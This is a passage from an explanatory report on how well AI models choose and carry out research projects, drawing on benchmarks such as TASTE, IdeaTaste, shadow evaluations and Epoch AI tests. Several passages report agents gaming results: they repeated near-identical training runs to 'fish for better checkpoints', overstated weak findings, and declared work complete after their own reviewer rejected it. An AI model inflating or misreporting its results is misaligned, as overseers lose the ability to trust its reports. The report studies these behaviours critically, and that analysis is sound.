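Trehan and Chopra repeated the pairs on which models had consistently chosen the alternative, this time asking the models to predict what the authors would choose. The models still picked the alternative in both orders 73% of the time, and switched fully to the authors' direction only 7% of the time. If the models could predict the authors' choices but preferred something else, they should have switched much more often. Most of these disagreements therefore seem to involve a failure to predict the authors' choices, whether or not the alternative was better.

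### Comparing AI proposals with the next year's papers

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) let AI agents propose any research idea within a field, rather than choose between two options. The four fields were machine learning systems, code generation, world models (which predict how an environment will change) and automated research. Each agent could search papers in its field published up to the end of 2025. The study compared more than 90,000 proposals with 11,566 papers that people published in those fields between January and August 2026.

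They compared what each proposal and paper cited, then what ideas each contained. For citations, they divided the number of sources two documents shared by the number of distinct sources cited across the two. If a proposal cites 20 papers, a published paper cites 30, and 10 appear in both, the overlap is 10/40, or 25%. They found the closest published paper for every proposal and the closest proposal for every published paper, averaged the overlap in each direction, and combined the two averages. Agents could score well only if their proposals resembled published papers and covered much of the field.

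To compare ideas, a language model summarised every document in five parts: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model compared each published paper with the five proposals most similar to it and checked which parts matched. Each part had a weight of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of human papers that had a match for that part among other human papers, so rarer matches counted for more. In machine learning systems, 28% of papers had a match for their problem but only 4% for their approach, so a matching approach counted about two and a half times as much as a matching problem.

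Zhong and colleagues also scored the human papers against each other. Human papers matched only 11% to 14% of one another's weighted content, and the agents averaged about 2%. The AI proposals reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The 18% is relative to the human score and is not the share of the next year's ideas that the agents anticipated.

The human level is also a demanding standard. Researchers publishing in 2026 could react to new models and to one another's recent work, while the agents had to work from the literature of 2025. Most tests used 300 proposals, while each area had between 1,136 and 5,188 human papers. The agents did only slightly better when they wrote as many proposals as there were papers. None of the six language models was among the strongest available, so the results may understate what leading models could do.

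Zhong and colleagues conclude that AI systems can find the directions a field will take, but struggle to turn them into the approaches that people go on to use. Agents given a topic or one another's work covered most of the broad tasks and methods in automated research. But the more detailed results, reported for two models, show a large gap in specific problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched the problems of human papers at only 4% to 18% of the human level, and Llama 4 Scout at 7% to 43%, depending on the area and how much guidance the model had.

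### Does matching people make a proposal better?

A proposal with no human counterpart could be a poor idea or one that people have overlooked. To find out, Zhong and colleagues asked 11 experienced reviewers to rate 96 AI proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without telling them which was which. Half of the proposals matched a published paper. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Quality | Human papers | AI proposals with a match | AI proposals without a match |
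|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.7 | 57.6 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 66.2 | 61.5 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 54.2 | 46.6 |
| Overall rating | 49.5 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

Reviewers thought the unmatched proposals were less likely to succeed than the matched ones, so there is little sign that they included many overlooked opportunities. But the two groups received almost the same overall ratings. Average ratings would also show little about a few exceptional ideas, and reviewers in the grant experiment by Boudreau and colleagues gave lower scores to highly novel proposals.

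The reviewers labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, but also 39% of the human papers, and these guesses may have influenced their scores. The human papers also had an advantage because their authors had already had the chance to drop or repair ideas that failed.

Differences between the models are another reason not to treat matching human ideas as a measure of quality. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but received by far the lowest overall rating, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched very few, yet its rating of 46.9 was close to the human average. It also scored higher than the human papers for soundness, presentation and contribution, though lower for feasibility and expected success. Each model's rating comes from only 16 proposals, but a model can evidently write respectable proposals that differ from what people publish.

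Baig and colleagues tried a more realistic competition in December 2025. They entered two AI-written proposals in the selection process for Anthropic's fellowship programme, against proposals from researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. Nobody noticed that AI had written them. One came 37th out of 74 and the other last. Baig and colleagues had picked the two from 40 candidates, so even the better result depended on human selection.

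### How alike are AI-generated ideas?

If AI systems all tend to propose the same kinds of project, asking several of them will add little to the range of candidates. For *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) collected the main ideas of 11,683 papers in machine learning and natural science. For each paper, they gave nine language models the titles and abstracts of four to eight earlier papers that had probably inspired it, and asked for a new idea.

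The models proposed bridging separate lines of work much more often than human researchers did, in 47.1% to 64.2% of their ideas compared with 12.1%. Synthesis was the main method in 22.5% to 38.7% of AI ideas and 5.1% of human ones. Human researchers more often tried to explain, measure or test something.

Some of this difference probably comes from the study's design. Chen and colleagues told the models to look for gaps across a handful of papers, which encourages ideas that connect those papers. They also compared each model's output with that of thousands of different research teams. One person who had to write 11,683 ideas would presumably repeat favourite approaches too.

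The choice of comparison also matters in other studies of AI similarity. A 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues described an "Artificial Hivemind", in which different models give much the same answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, models were asked for a metaphor about time, and their answers supposedly formed two groups, rivers and weavers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the request with newer models and found that 80.5% of answers used a river, but the rest included many different images. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the 12 topics tested.

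Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as their baseline for similarity, and such answers have little in common. Schaeffer and colleagues instead used pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs still passed the original paper's threshold for strong similarity. Pairs in the original data passed it two to three times as often, so some of the similarity was real. Neither paper measured how varied people's answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

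Zhong and colleagues' results agree with this. They measured the variety of a set of proposals as the share of each proposal's content that did not appear in similar proposals. In machine learning systems, the variety of the K2 Horizon model's proposals rose from 49% to 83% when each agent received its own topic, close to the 85% for human papers. But the proposals came hardly any closer to human ideas. Assigning topics can therefore give a laboratory a more varied list of proposals, but the laboratory still needs someone to choose among them.

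AI judges may share preferences as well. In Trehan and Chopra's test, at least four of the eight models consistently rejected the authors' direction on 24 of the 80 pairs. If the models had disagreed with the authors independently of one another, this would have happened on about 11 pairs. The models may share a bias, or the alternatives may have been better on those pairs.

### Is disagreement an error or a different taste?

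The ten-project example took its judges' accuracies from TASTE, where Fable 5 scored 60% and the researchers scored 77%. Accuracy in the example meant picking the more valuable project, but TASTE measures agreement with people, which is weaker evidence of good choices if people judge value poorly.

Suppose researchers' ratings correlate with true value at 0.31, the level estimated earlier for NIH reviewers and citations. If a model's ratings correlate with the researchers' at 0.75, and it has no other insight, its ratings will correlate with value at 0.75 × 0.31, or about 0.23. It will then pick the more valuable of two projects 57% of the time. A model whose ratings correlate with the researchers' at only 0.31 will do so 53% of the time. Raising the correlation with researchers from 0.31 to 0.75 would therefore increase how often the model agrees with them about a pair of projects from 60%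 to 77%, but would increase how often it picks the more valuable one by only about four percentage points.

A model that judges projects better could even agree with researchers less often. If a model's ratings correlated with value at 0.5, it would pick the more valuable of two projects two-thirds of the time. But if its errors were unrelated to the researchers', its ratings would correlate with theirs at only about 0.15, and it would agree with them on 55% of random pairs. Agreement should be somewhat higher on TASTE, which includes only pairs that a researcher scored far apart, but a low score still does not by itself show that a model has poor judgement.

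Other evidence suggests that many of the models' disagreements are errors. A proposal's position in a list does not affect its quality, so a preference that changes with the order cannot reflect a considered judgment. Different values also cannot explain why models judged proposals by how well the proposals answered a question, even after being told not to, or why models failed to predict what authors would recommend.

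The main evidence for a real difference in taste is that the models could recognise novelty but did not favour it. Some caution about novelty is reasonable, given the winner's curse. But the researchers, who were choosing four-month projects for a small team, tended to prefer the more novel proposals, even though the models rated the researchers' preferred proposals as less tractable.

None of these tests could show that a model has better taste than experienced researchers, because they use the researchers' choices as the standard. If a model rejects a proposal that most researchers like, asking more researchers will show only how unusual the model's view is. To find out who was right, somebody would have to carry out both the model's preferred project and the researchers'.

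## What happens when AI systems carry out research they have designed?

In the first large study that carried out AI-generated research ideas, people did the work. AI agents can now generate ideas and carry them out, although people still set the main question in nearly every test.

### Ideas that looked better before anyone tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked 49 researchers in language processing to write one project idea each. All the ideas concerned prompting, which means improving a language model's results by changing its instructions. The researchers chose from seven topics, such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet competed with them by writing 4,000 ideas on each topic. Only about 200 per topic were distinct, and the agent ranked its ideas by comparing them in pairs.

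A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing which came from AI. The AI ideas scored 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The overall ratings were much closer, at 4.85 and 4.68, and that difference could be due to chance. The human writers may also have held back their best work. Most thought of an idea on the spot, and on average they placed it only in the top 43% of their past ideas.

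A year later, in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas. The researchers picked topics they knew and received randomly assigned ideas within those topics. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours each and wrote short papers, which 58 reviewers judged without knowing where the ideas came from.

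| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four measures. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects, those differences could be due to chance. There is therefore strong evidence that the AI ideas lost their advantage, but only weak evidence that they ended up worse than the human ideas.

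Poor execution does not explain the drop. Reviewers thought the researchers had followed both kinds of idea equally faithfully and gave their code the same average score. Researchers with AI ideas spent less time on them, 94 hours compared with 113, which might account for a little of the difference.

A better explanation is that reviewers of a proposal often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they could see that some methods barely beat simple alternatives, and they noticed missing comparisons and how much computing some methods needed. Some AI ideas had appealed to reviewers because of experiments that were too expensive to run. One idea was to have native speakers of several languages rate a model's answers, and a reviewer thought this could be a major contribution. The researcher who carried it out used a language model as the judge instead, and a later reviewer criticised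 the lack of human ratings. The same thing happened to five other AI ideas, but leaving out all six did not change the main result.

The way the agent chose its ideas may also have contributed. Si and colleagues picked the agent's ranking method because it was good at telling accepted conference papers from rejected ones. If the ranking and the reviewers both favoured proposals that merely sounded publishable, many of those proposals would end up at the top of a long list.

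Claude 3.5 Sonnet is long out of date, and prompting projects are small, so these scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. A more lasting result is that, on most measures, an idea's score before execution was only weakly related to its score afterwards. The AI ideas that reviewers found most exciting tended to be among the least exciting once carried out.

### Where the agents' judgement failed

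*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) introduces a "shadow evaluation" to test agents that carry out their own ideas. An agent receives the central question of a paper that is not yet public, and the paper's authors grade the agent's answer as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings, and the graders have already spent months on the same question.

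Kirgis and colleagues took research questions from two papers. The first was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how people can control them. The second was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike those it was designed for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and extra computing power for experiments. The authors gave the resulting papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

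The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faults in their computing environment and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made predictions on this point had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents' first hypotheses also seemed reasonable to the authors, and similar to the authors' own early ideas.

The agents then tested those hypotheses badly, mostly on datasets that were small, artificial or hand-picked. In the persona project, the agent studied five traits that it had chosen to be nearly unrelated, which made them unusually easy to separate. A positive result on such traits would be weak evidence about personas in general.

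The agents also drew conclusions too early. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and three methods, but it stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method gave some encouraging results. The agent working on tables considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, although it had about 110 hours left. It then argued that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, which one of the original authors, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts. David Africa, who graded the persona paper, noted that each time the agent gave up a hypothesis, it replaced it with a more limited and duller one.

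Criticism did not lead the agents to fix their research. AI reviewers identified many of the faults that the authors later found, including the hand-picked traits, and the agents' own reviews never recommended acceptance. But the agents gave serious and minor criticisms similar weight, and usually responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims. They gave too much weight to the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an automated tool that had recommended accepting their drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also warns against relying on that tool alone. The models tested in *TASTE* similarly could recognise novelty but gave it almost no weight when choosing.

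Finally, each agent spent only about 40% of its budget for model use before stopping. One declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its own reviewer had rejected the paper again. Both agents then received an extra day, but their papers still fell short.

More persistence might not have been enough. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the project on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol, using a program that restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. The agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It used most of the money to try different hypotheses, so it had little left to test the best one properly. It found realistic data, which the earlier agent had mostly failed to do, but it still made no novel contribution.

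Two questions are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. They may also have preferred their own approach to the problem. The agents had to submit a paper whatever they found, which may have encouraged them to present a failed search as a discovery. The study's core team includes people known for doubting that runaway AI progress is imminent, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that this could have influenced the design. But a slightly harsh grader would not give a good conference paper a 1 or a 2, and the reported faults are specific enough for other experts to check.

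### Failing to find a known invention

The agents in the shadow evaluations had no score to measure their progress. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test that provided one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a post-training method that improved on a strong existing one. Each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time and no internet access.

Epoch AI compared the models' inventions with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. But Sol's method slowed training considerably, and at similar training times the figure was only 15%. Owen's longer report of the same name (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which Owen and Bye treat as no real improvement. Even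 Sol's small gain seems to have come from methods it already knew.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs and keeping the best. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Because of the winner's curse, an agent that runs the same method ten times and reports the highest score will overstate the result by an average of 1.54 standard deviations of random variation, so a laboratory that chose its next project from such reports would be choosing partly on luck.

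The models had evidently failed to think of SDPO or anything as good, but Fable 5 fell short of the original result even when Epoch AI gave it the SDPO paper. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the best score by partly reconstructing the method, while Fable 5.1 began to reconstruct it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. An agent can choose a good method and still fail if it cannot make the method work or abandons it too soon.

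SDPO is a demanding standard because it is a published success. Most researchers trying to invent a training method with the same resources would probably not match it either. The result for Fable 5 may also understate what the underlying model can do, since Kirgis and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

Some of these weaknesses persist in the latest models. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra. On the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own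 work to better work by people, which would make it harder for them to notice when a project needed a fresh start.

### Beating people on a fixed score

AI agents have done far better on some problems where people supplied both the question and a way to score the answers. In Anthropic's automated weak-to-strong researcher (2026), for example, a group of agents worked in parallel on how a weak AI model can train a stronger one. The problem matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves.

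Researchers measure success by how much of the stronger model's potential the training brings out:

share of gap recovered = (score reached − weak model's score) / (strong model's best score − weak model's score).

Two human researchers recovered 23% of the gap between the weak model's score and the strong model's best score, and the agents recovered 97%. The strong model's best score is its score when it learns from correct answers instead of the weak model's answers. If the weak model scored 60% on a test and the strong model's best score were 80%, recovering 23% of the gap would bring the strong model to 64.6%, and recovering 97% would bring it to 79.4%.

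The agents chose the methods and experiments, so they did more than carry out someone else's plan. But Anthropic's researchers had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the agents could check each idea against it. The human effort was limited, so 23% is not the most that people could achieve. The project's result also did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

The agents' advantage could have come from faster coding as well as from better choices. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separated the two by having the same AI coding agent do all the programming. In each of the eight AI research tasks, a model or a human expert decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results. Every attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one Nvidia H100 chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and compared the models with the best expert attempt.

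The study measured judgement by how much computing a researcher needed to reach a given score, with less meaning better judgement. If an expert needs 40 hours of computing and a model needs 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, so it would need about 17 hours to match the expert's 40. The margin of error is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but even the lower figure puts the model ahead of the best expert attempts. Each of the model's attempts also cost about one-thirtieth as much.

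This is strong evidence that a current model can choose experiments well when somebody has defined the goal. It is much stronger evidence than a prediction test, because the model had to build on the results of its own choices. But Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to give quick feedback and be easy to score. Researchers seldom have a reliable way to score whether an explanation is important, or whether six failed attempts are enough to abandon a question.

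Models can also fail to test a good idea on a task with a clear score. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes an attempt to train an image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable 5 beat the existing record with an idea that two other models had considered but never tried.

An idea that wins such a contest may have little value elsewhere. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, 18 models made 153 attempts, some lasting up to eight days, to speed up the training of a small language model. The company is not confident that methods found this way would work at larger scales or be useful in training real models.

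The failure with SDPO and the success on *TasteVal* both came from tests with fixed scores, but the tests used different comparisons. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with people who had the same budget, while Epoch AI compared them with an invention that had already worked. *TasteVal* also used a newer model, and tasks on which a person could make substantial progress within 40 hours. The two results are compatible if current models choose experiments better than most experts on a short, well-defined task, but rarely produce the kind of method that becomes a notable paper.

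### Exploring for longer without a score

If agents abandon good questions too easily, a different working environment might help. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested an environment called Station. Six agents, running models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, choose their own lines of research, run experiments and read one another's papers. A run lasts 300 rounds, and each agent acts once per round.

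Du and Chung added two rules to keep the agents on worthwhile questions. Each agent must submit a proposal to a supervising AI agent and commit to it for a fixed period. It may change direction early only in exceptional cases, such as when it lacks essential software. Every 50 rounds, the agents must stop and consider whether a human researcher in the field would find their work important.

They gave the agents the main questions from three papers presented at a leading machine learning conference, along with the materials needed for experiments, but withheld the findings and blocked the internet. They had divided each paper's findings into about ten parts, and a language model counted how many the agents rediscovered. A human expert's blind assessment largely matched the model's count. The table compares Station with two other research systems, which had the same amount of time for experiments.

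| Question | Station | Codex Multiagent-v2 | AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing AI form plans? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple hidden structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
| How do networks with memory represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

The ranges for AI Scientist-v2 cover versions running three different models. Contamination may have helped all the systems. Station did best on the planning paper, which appeared in 2025, about a year before some of the models. But the other systems used the same kinds of models and rediscovered far less, so memory alone cannot explain Station's lead.

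Station did worst on the question about time, where the agents had the most freedom. The original researchers wanted to explain how the networks store and forget information, a question that came without a score. Station's agents often tried to improve the networks' memory instead, apparently because that gave them a score to raise. Du and Chung call this the streetlight effect, after the habit of searching where the light is good.

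The percentages also do not account for wasted effort, since a system can rediscover most of a paper's findings and still spend much of its time on unimportant questions. To check for this, Du and Chung asked one of the planning paper's authors to rate 24 of the agents' proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings. The author gave 18 of them 1 or 2 out of 5, mostly because they concerned details that would reveal little about the main question. These ratings are weak evidence because they come from one person, who had also chosen a different approach, but they are consistent with the agents' behaviour on the question about time.

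Station has also produced results that may be new. In one project, the agents studied how a model can acquire a trait, such as a liking for cats, by training on another model's apparently unrelated number sequences. The effect was strongest when the training could change the model by a moderate amount. Human researchers independently reported the same finding after the agents' training data cutoff. The agents then trained only the model's early layers and restored the effect in a case where it had failed. Du and Chung believe nobody had reported this before, but they picked out the promising findings themselves rather than leaving that to the agents.

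### Selection, execution or persistence?

These studies gave AI very different amounts of freedom. The table shows who made the main choices.

| Study | Problem | Method | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, AI ideas | People set the topic, AI chose the question | AI, carried out by people | Reviewers' scores |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The papers' authors | AI | The authors' grades |
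| Owen and Bye | Epoch AI | AI | Share of SDPO's gain |
| Hong | Epoch AI | AI | Epoch AI's standard for employees |
| Anthropic's weak-to-strong researcher | Anthropic's researchers | AI | Share of gap recovered |
| Jaffe and Sherburn | Jaffe and Sherburn | AI, coded by a separate agent | Computing needed to match an expert |
| Du and Chung, rediscovery | People set the main question, AI chose narrower ones | AI | Share of published findings recovered |

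Poor selection most clearly explains why the AI ideas in Si and colleagues' study disappointed. People carried out the AI and human ideas to about the same standard, so most of the extra decline in the AI ideas' ratings must come from the ideas themselves or from reviewers' inflated expectations of them. Either way, anyone who had relied on the first ratings would have chosen badly.

In the shadow evaluations, people had already chosen the main problem, and the agents were competent engineers. The papers failed mainly because the agents had poor tactical taste, especially in choosing data and judging what a few experiments could prove. A lack of persistence contributed, but GPT-5.6 Sol worked until it had spent its whole budget and did no better.

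Execution accounts for more of the failure to match SDPO. The agents did not find a comparable idea, but Fable 5 also could not fully reproduce the gain when given the paper. Owen and Bye's summary does not show exactly how much of the failure came from ideas and how much from execution, because the models that knew the method also differed in other ways. In Epoch AI's study of real work, relying on first attempts looks like a lack of persistence, while missing the key findings is a failure of judgement about results.

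Du and Chung come closest to measuring persistence. When they removed both the supervisor and the regular reflection, Station's score on the planning question fell from 75.8% to 57.9%, and the average project shortened from 67 rounds to 55.5. The two rules accounted for about a third of Station's lead over the best rival system on that question. With them, Station also made about two-fifths of the findings it missed without them. Persistence does not explain all of this gain, because the reflection also prompts agents to consider whether their question matters. In one case, it led an agent to switch from studying how the game-playing AI tracked walls to studying movable boxes, which were much more relevant to planning.

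None of the agents had to choose a research problem from an entire field and then show that the choice was worthwhile. The closest evidence is unfavourable to AI. A 2024 model's 24 prompting ideas lost their apparent advantage when people tried them, and one expert thought most of the 24 side projects proposed in Station were unimportant. These two results are far too little to establish how good current models are at strategic taste. There is much better evidence that models can choose experiments well once somebody has given them a goal and a score.

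## What would a sound test require, and can progress be forecast?

A laboratory that chooses one project out of ten eventually finds out what that project was worth, but not what the other nine would have been worth, so it can't tell whether it chose well. Most tests of problem selection instead check whether a judge agrees with choices people have already made, which penalises a judge for disagreeing even when its own choice would have been better.

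### Running the experiments that ranked last

One solution is to carry out every candidate, including those the judge would have rejected. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) did this with small experiments. Six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing. For each paper they proposed five inexpensive experiments, once working alone and once as a team of agents. They also set a threshold for each result, estimated the chance of passing it, and ranked the five. A separate AI agent then attempted all 415 experiments, and three models judged the results without knowing who had proposed them.

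The agents' top choice was the experiment the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick. This is weak evidence of skill, because taking the experiment an agent had written down first worked about as well. The agents' choices were ahead by 3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 15. The agents' forecasts were also not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that had seen only the paper and the five plans.

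The experiments were small enough to run in 45 minutes on one graphics processor, and models made all the judgements of value. Two of the three judging models were among the six under test. The agents knew that every experiment would run, so they had less reason to rank them carefully.

Foster and colleagues compared whole research programmes with and without a language model choosing what to run. This kind of comparison doesn't require knowing what each rejected option was worth, but it works only if both programmes pursue the same goal and somebody can score the results.

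### Slow feedback, leaks and misleading scores

Important projects can take years to show their value, by which time the models in the test will be obsolete. *TastyBench* used early citation rates instead, but highly novel papers tend to gain recognition slowly. A better compromise is to score every project on an early result specified in advance, then reassess a random sample years later. If the early results predict the later ones poorly, testers will know to give the early results less weight.

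Judges can best protect against contamination by committing to their predictions before the outcomes exist. Zhong and colleagues have opened a public leaderboard that compares AI proposals with papers published afterwards. Tests on past research need a strict cut-off date for everything the judge sees. PreScience, a benchmark from the non-profit institute Ai2, applies a cut-off even to authors' citation counts, which it gives as they stood on the day a paper came out.

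Well-known authors and popular topics attract citations whatever a project's merits. Testers can remove the authors' names and also score a simple rule that uses only the authors' track records and the topic's popularity. A judge has to beat that rule to show any insight into the projects themselves.

Developers who train a model against a test can also raise its score without improving its choices. Suppose a proxy has a 0.5 correlation with a project's value and otherwise reflects fashion. A model that picks the project with the higher proxy score 60% of the time, and has no other insight, picks the more valuable project about 55% of the time. If training teaches it only about fashion, its accuracy on the proxy could rise to 77% while its accuracy on value stays at 55%. Testers can detect this by testing the model on a kind of outcome it wasn't trained on. For example, they could train it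 on citations and test whether it predicts which findings replicate and which methods other researchers adopt.

Finally, individually good choices may make a poor research programme. If ten projects each have a 20% chance of success and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one will work is 89%. If they are ten variations on one idea that all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20%. Pairwise comparisons would not distinguish these two sets. On one of Kanke's papers, the four larger models all began with the same check of a correctness argument, both alone and in teams. Judges should therefore choose a whole set of projects, and testers should score what the set achieves, counting duplicate findings once.

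### How many comparisons are enough?

*TASTE*, the test of agreement with AI safety researchers, has 92 pairs. If a judge guesses on 92 independent pairs, the share it gets right has a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5/92), or 5.2 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is therefore about 10 points either side of 50%. A model with a true accuracy of 60% has only about a 50% chance of scoring high enough to rule out guessing.

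Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, known as 80% power. To distinguish a true accuracy of *p* from guessing, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, they need approximately

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − 0.5)]² pairs.

The table gives the result for two accuracies, along with the numbers needed to compare two models.

| Comparison | Independent pairs needed |
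|---|---|
| 60% accuracy against guessing | 194 |
| 55% accuracy against guessing | 783 |
| 60% against 65%, models tested on different pairs | 1,470 for each model |
| 60% against 65%, same pairs, different answers on a fifth of them | About 625 in total |

Testing both models on the same pairs helps because pairs on which they give the same answer cannot affect the difference between their scores. The more often the models agree, the fewer pairs the test needs.

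The pairs in *TASTE* are not independent, because Baig and colleagues drew them from only 50 proposals and a few researchers supplied most of the answers. If the 92 pairs carry as much information as 60 independent ones, the margin of error grows to about 13 points. Adding more pairs from the same proposals and researchers would do little to reduce it.

The test gives stronger evidence that the models trail the researchers. The 77% estimate for people is based on 85 pairs, so its margin of error is about 9 points. The difference between that and Claude Fable 5's 60% is 17 points, with a margin of about 13 points if the pairs are independent. So the researchers probably match one another's preferences better than the model does, but the size of the gap is very uncertain.

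### An experiment with partly random funding

A stronger experiment would apply Kanke's approach to full research projects. People and AI systems would contribute, say, 400 proposals, and editors would remove the names and rewrite the proposals in a common style. Experienced researchers and several AI systems would each rank all 400 and commit to their rankings.

The organisers then use a weighted lottery to choose which projects to fund. Proposals in the top quarter of the combined ranking have a 75% chance of funding and the others have a 35% chance, so about 180 receive it. Because the organisers know these chances, they can correct for them by counting each funded project from the top quarter as 1/0.75, or 1.33, projects and every other funded project as 1/0.35, or 2.86. With these weights, the funded projects represent the whole pool, including the proposals that nobody carried out.

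The organisers assign the projects at random to teams with similar experience, time and computing power. Judges score the results after one year and again after five, without knowing where a project came from or how it ranked. The organisers can then compare every ranking with what the projects achieved.

In the normal model used earlier, the ratings of a judge with 60% accuracy correlate with value at 0.31. Detecting that correlation with 80% power takes about 80 projects, far fewer than the 388 needed for 194 separate pairs, because the organisers can compare every project with every other. The final scores will also be noisy, and if they correlate with true value at 0.67, the earlier estimate for a conference committee, the experiment needs about 180 projects, or slightly more to allow for the unequal weights. Distinguishing a 60% judge from a 65% judge would take about 550 projects per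 judge even with perfect final scores, though fewer if both ranked the same projects.

Most of the cost would come from carrying out the projects. In Si and colleagues' study, researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each small prompting project. At $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts' time, labour for 180 such projects would cost about $2.2 million.

More ambitious projects would cost far more. The programme behind *TASTE* plans four-month projects for one or two people, with up to $15,000 a month for computing. Each project would cost about $140,000 with one researcher at the same hourly rate and the full computing budget, so 180 projects would cost about $26 million. By comparison, four researchers could each spend ten minutes on every one of the 400 proposals for about $32,000.

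Research funders already run lotteries that could provide much of this experiment. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used one since 2013 to choose among eligible proposals for its Explorer Grants. In 2022 the British Academy began a trial that draws lots among the small-grant applications that meet its quality standard. If people and AI systems ranked the anonymised applications before such a draw, the funder could later compare their rankings with the winners' results. The projects would go ahead anyway, so the main extra work would be ranking the proposals and judging the results. But the winners would carry out their own proposals, so differences in execution would still affect the comparison.

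The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a narrower lottery, limited to applications near the funding line that reviewers cannot separate. Because these applications cover a narrow range of assessed quality, the draws would be less informative about judgement in general, but they would test whether an AI system can detect differences that reviewers miss.

Even the full experiment would have two important weaknesses. First, random assignment separates the idea from the person who proposed it, but the best problem depends partly on who will work on it. Second, if 2% of projects provide most of the value, a sample of 180 will contain only three or four of them. The experiment would therefore reveal little about whether judges can recognise exceptional projects, though it could measure how well they sort ordinary ones.

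Kanke suggests a cheaper next step, in which an AI agent divides a fixed research budget among its own experiments and can reallocate it after the first results. Human researchers would receive the same budget. The experiments in *rTaste* cost about $3 to $5 each, including the work of proposing them, so a large trial would be affordable. The trial would still measure skill at choosing small experiments that follow a given paper, which is closer to tactical than strategic taste.

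### Trends that point in different directions

| Measure | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, next step | From 51% to 64% between November 2025 and April 2026 | Steps in investigations already under way |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, computing needed to match an expert | Efficiency doubling every 3.0 months since December 2025 | Experiments with a fixed goal |
| Jaffe and Sherburn, final score | Doubling every 14.6 months since 2023 | The same experiments |
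| Baig and colleagues, agreement with researchers | No clear trend between October 2025 and July 2026 | Judging proposals |
| Tong and colleagues, citations | From 70% to 83% after training | Judging abstracts, usually with results |

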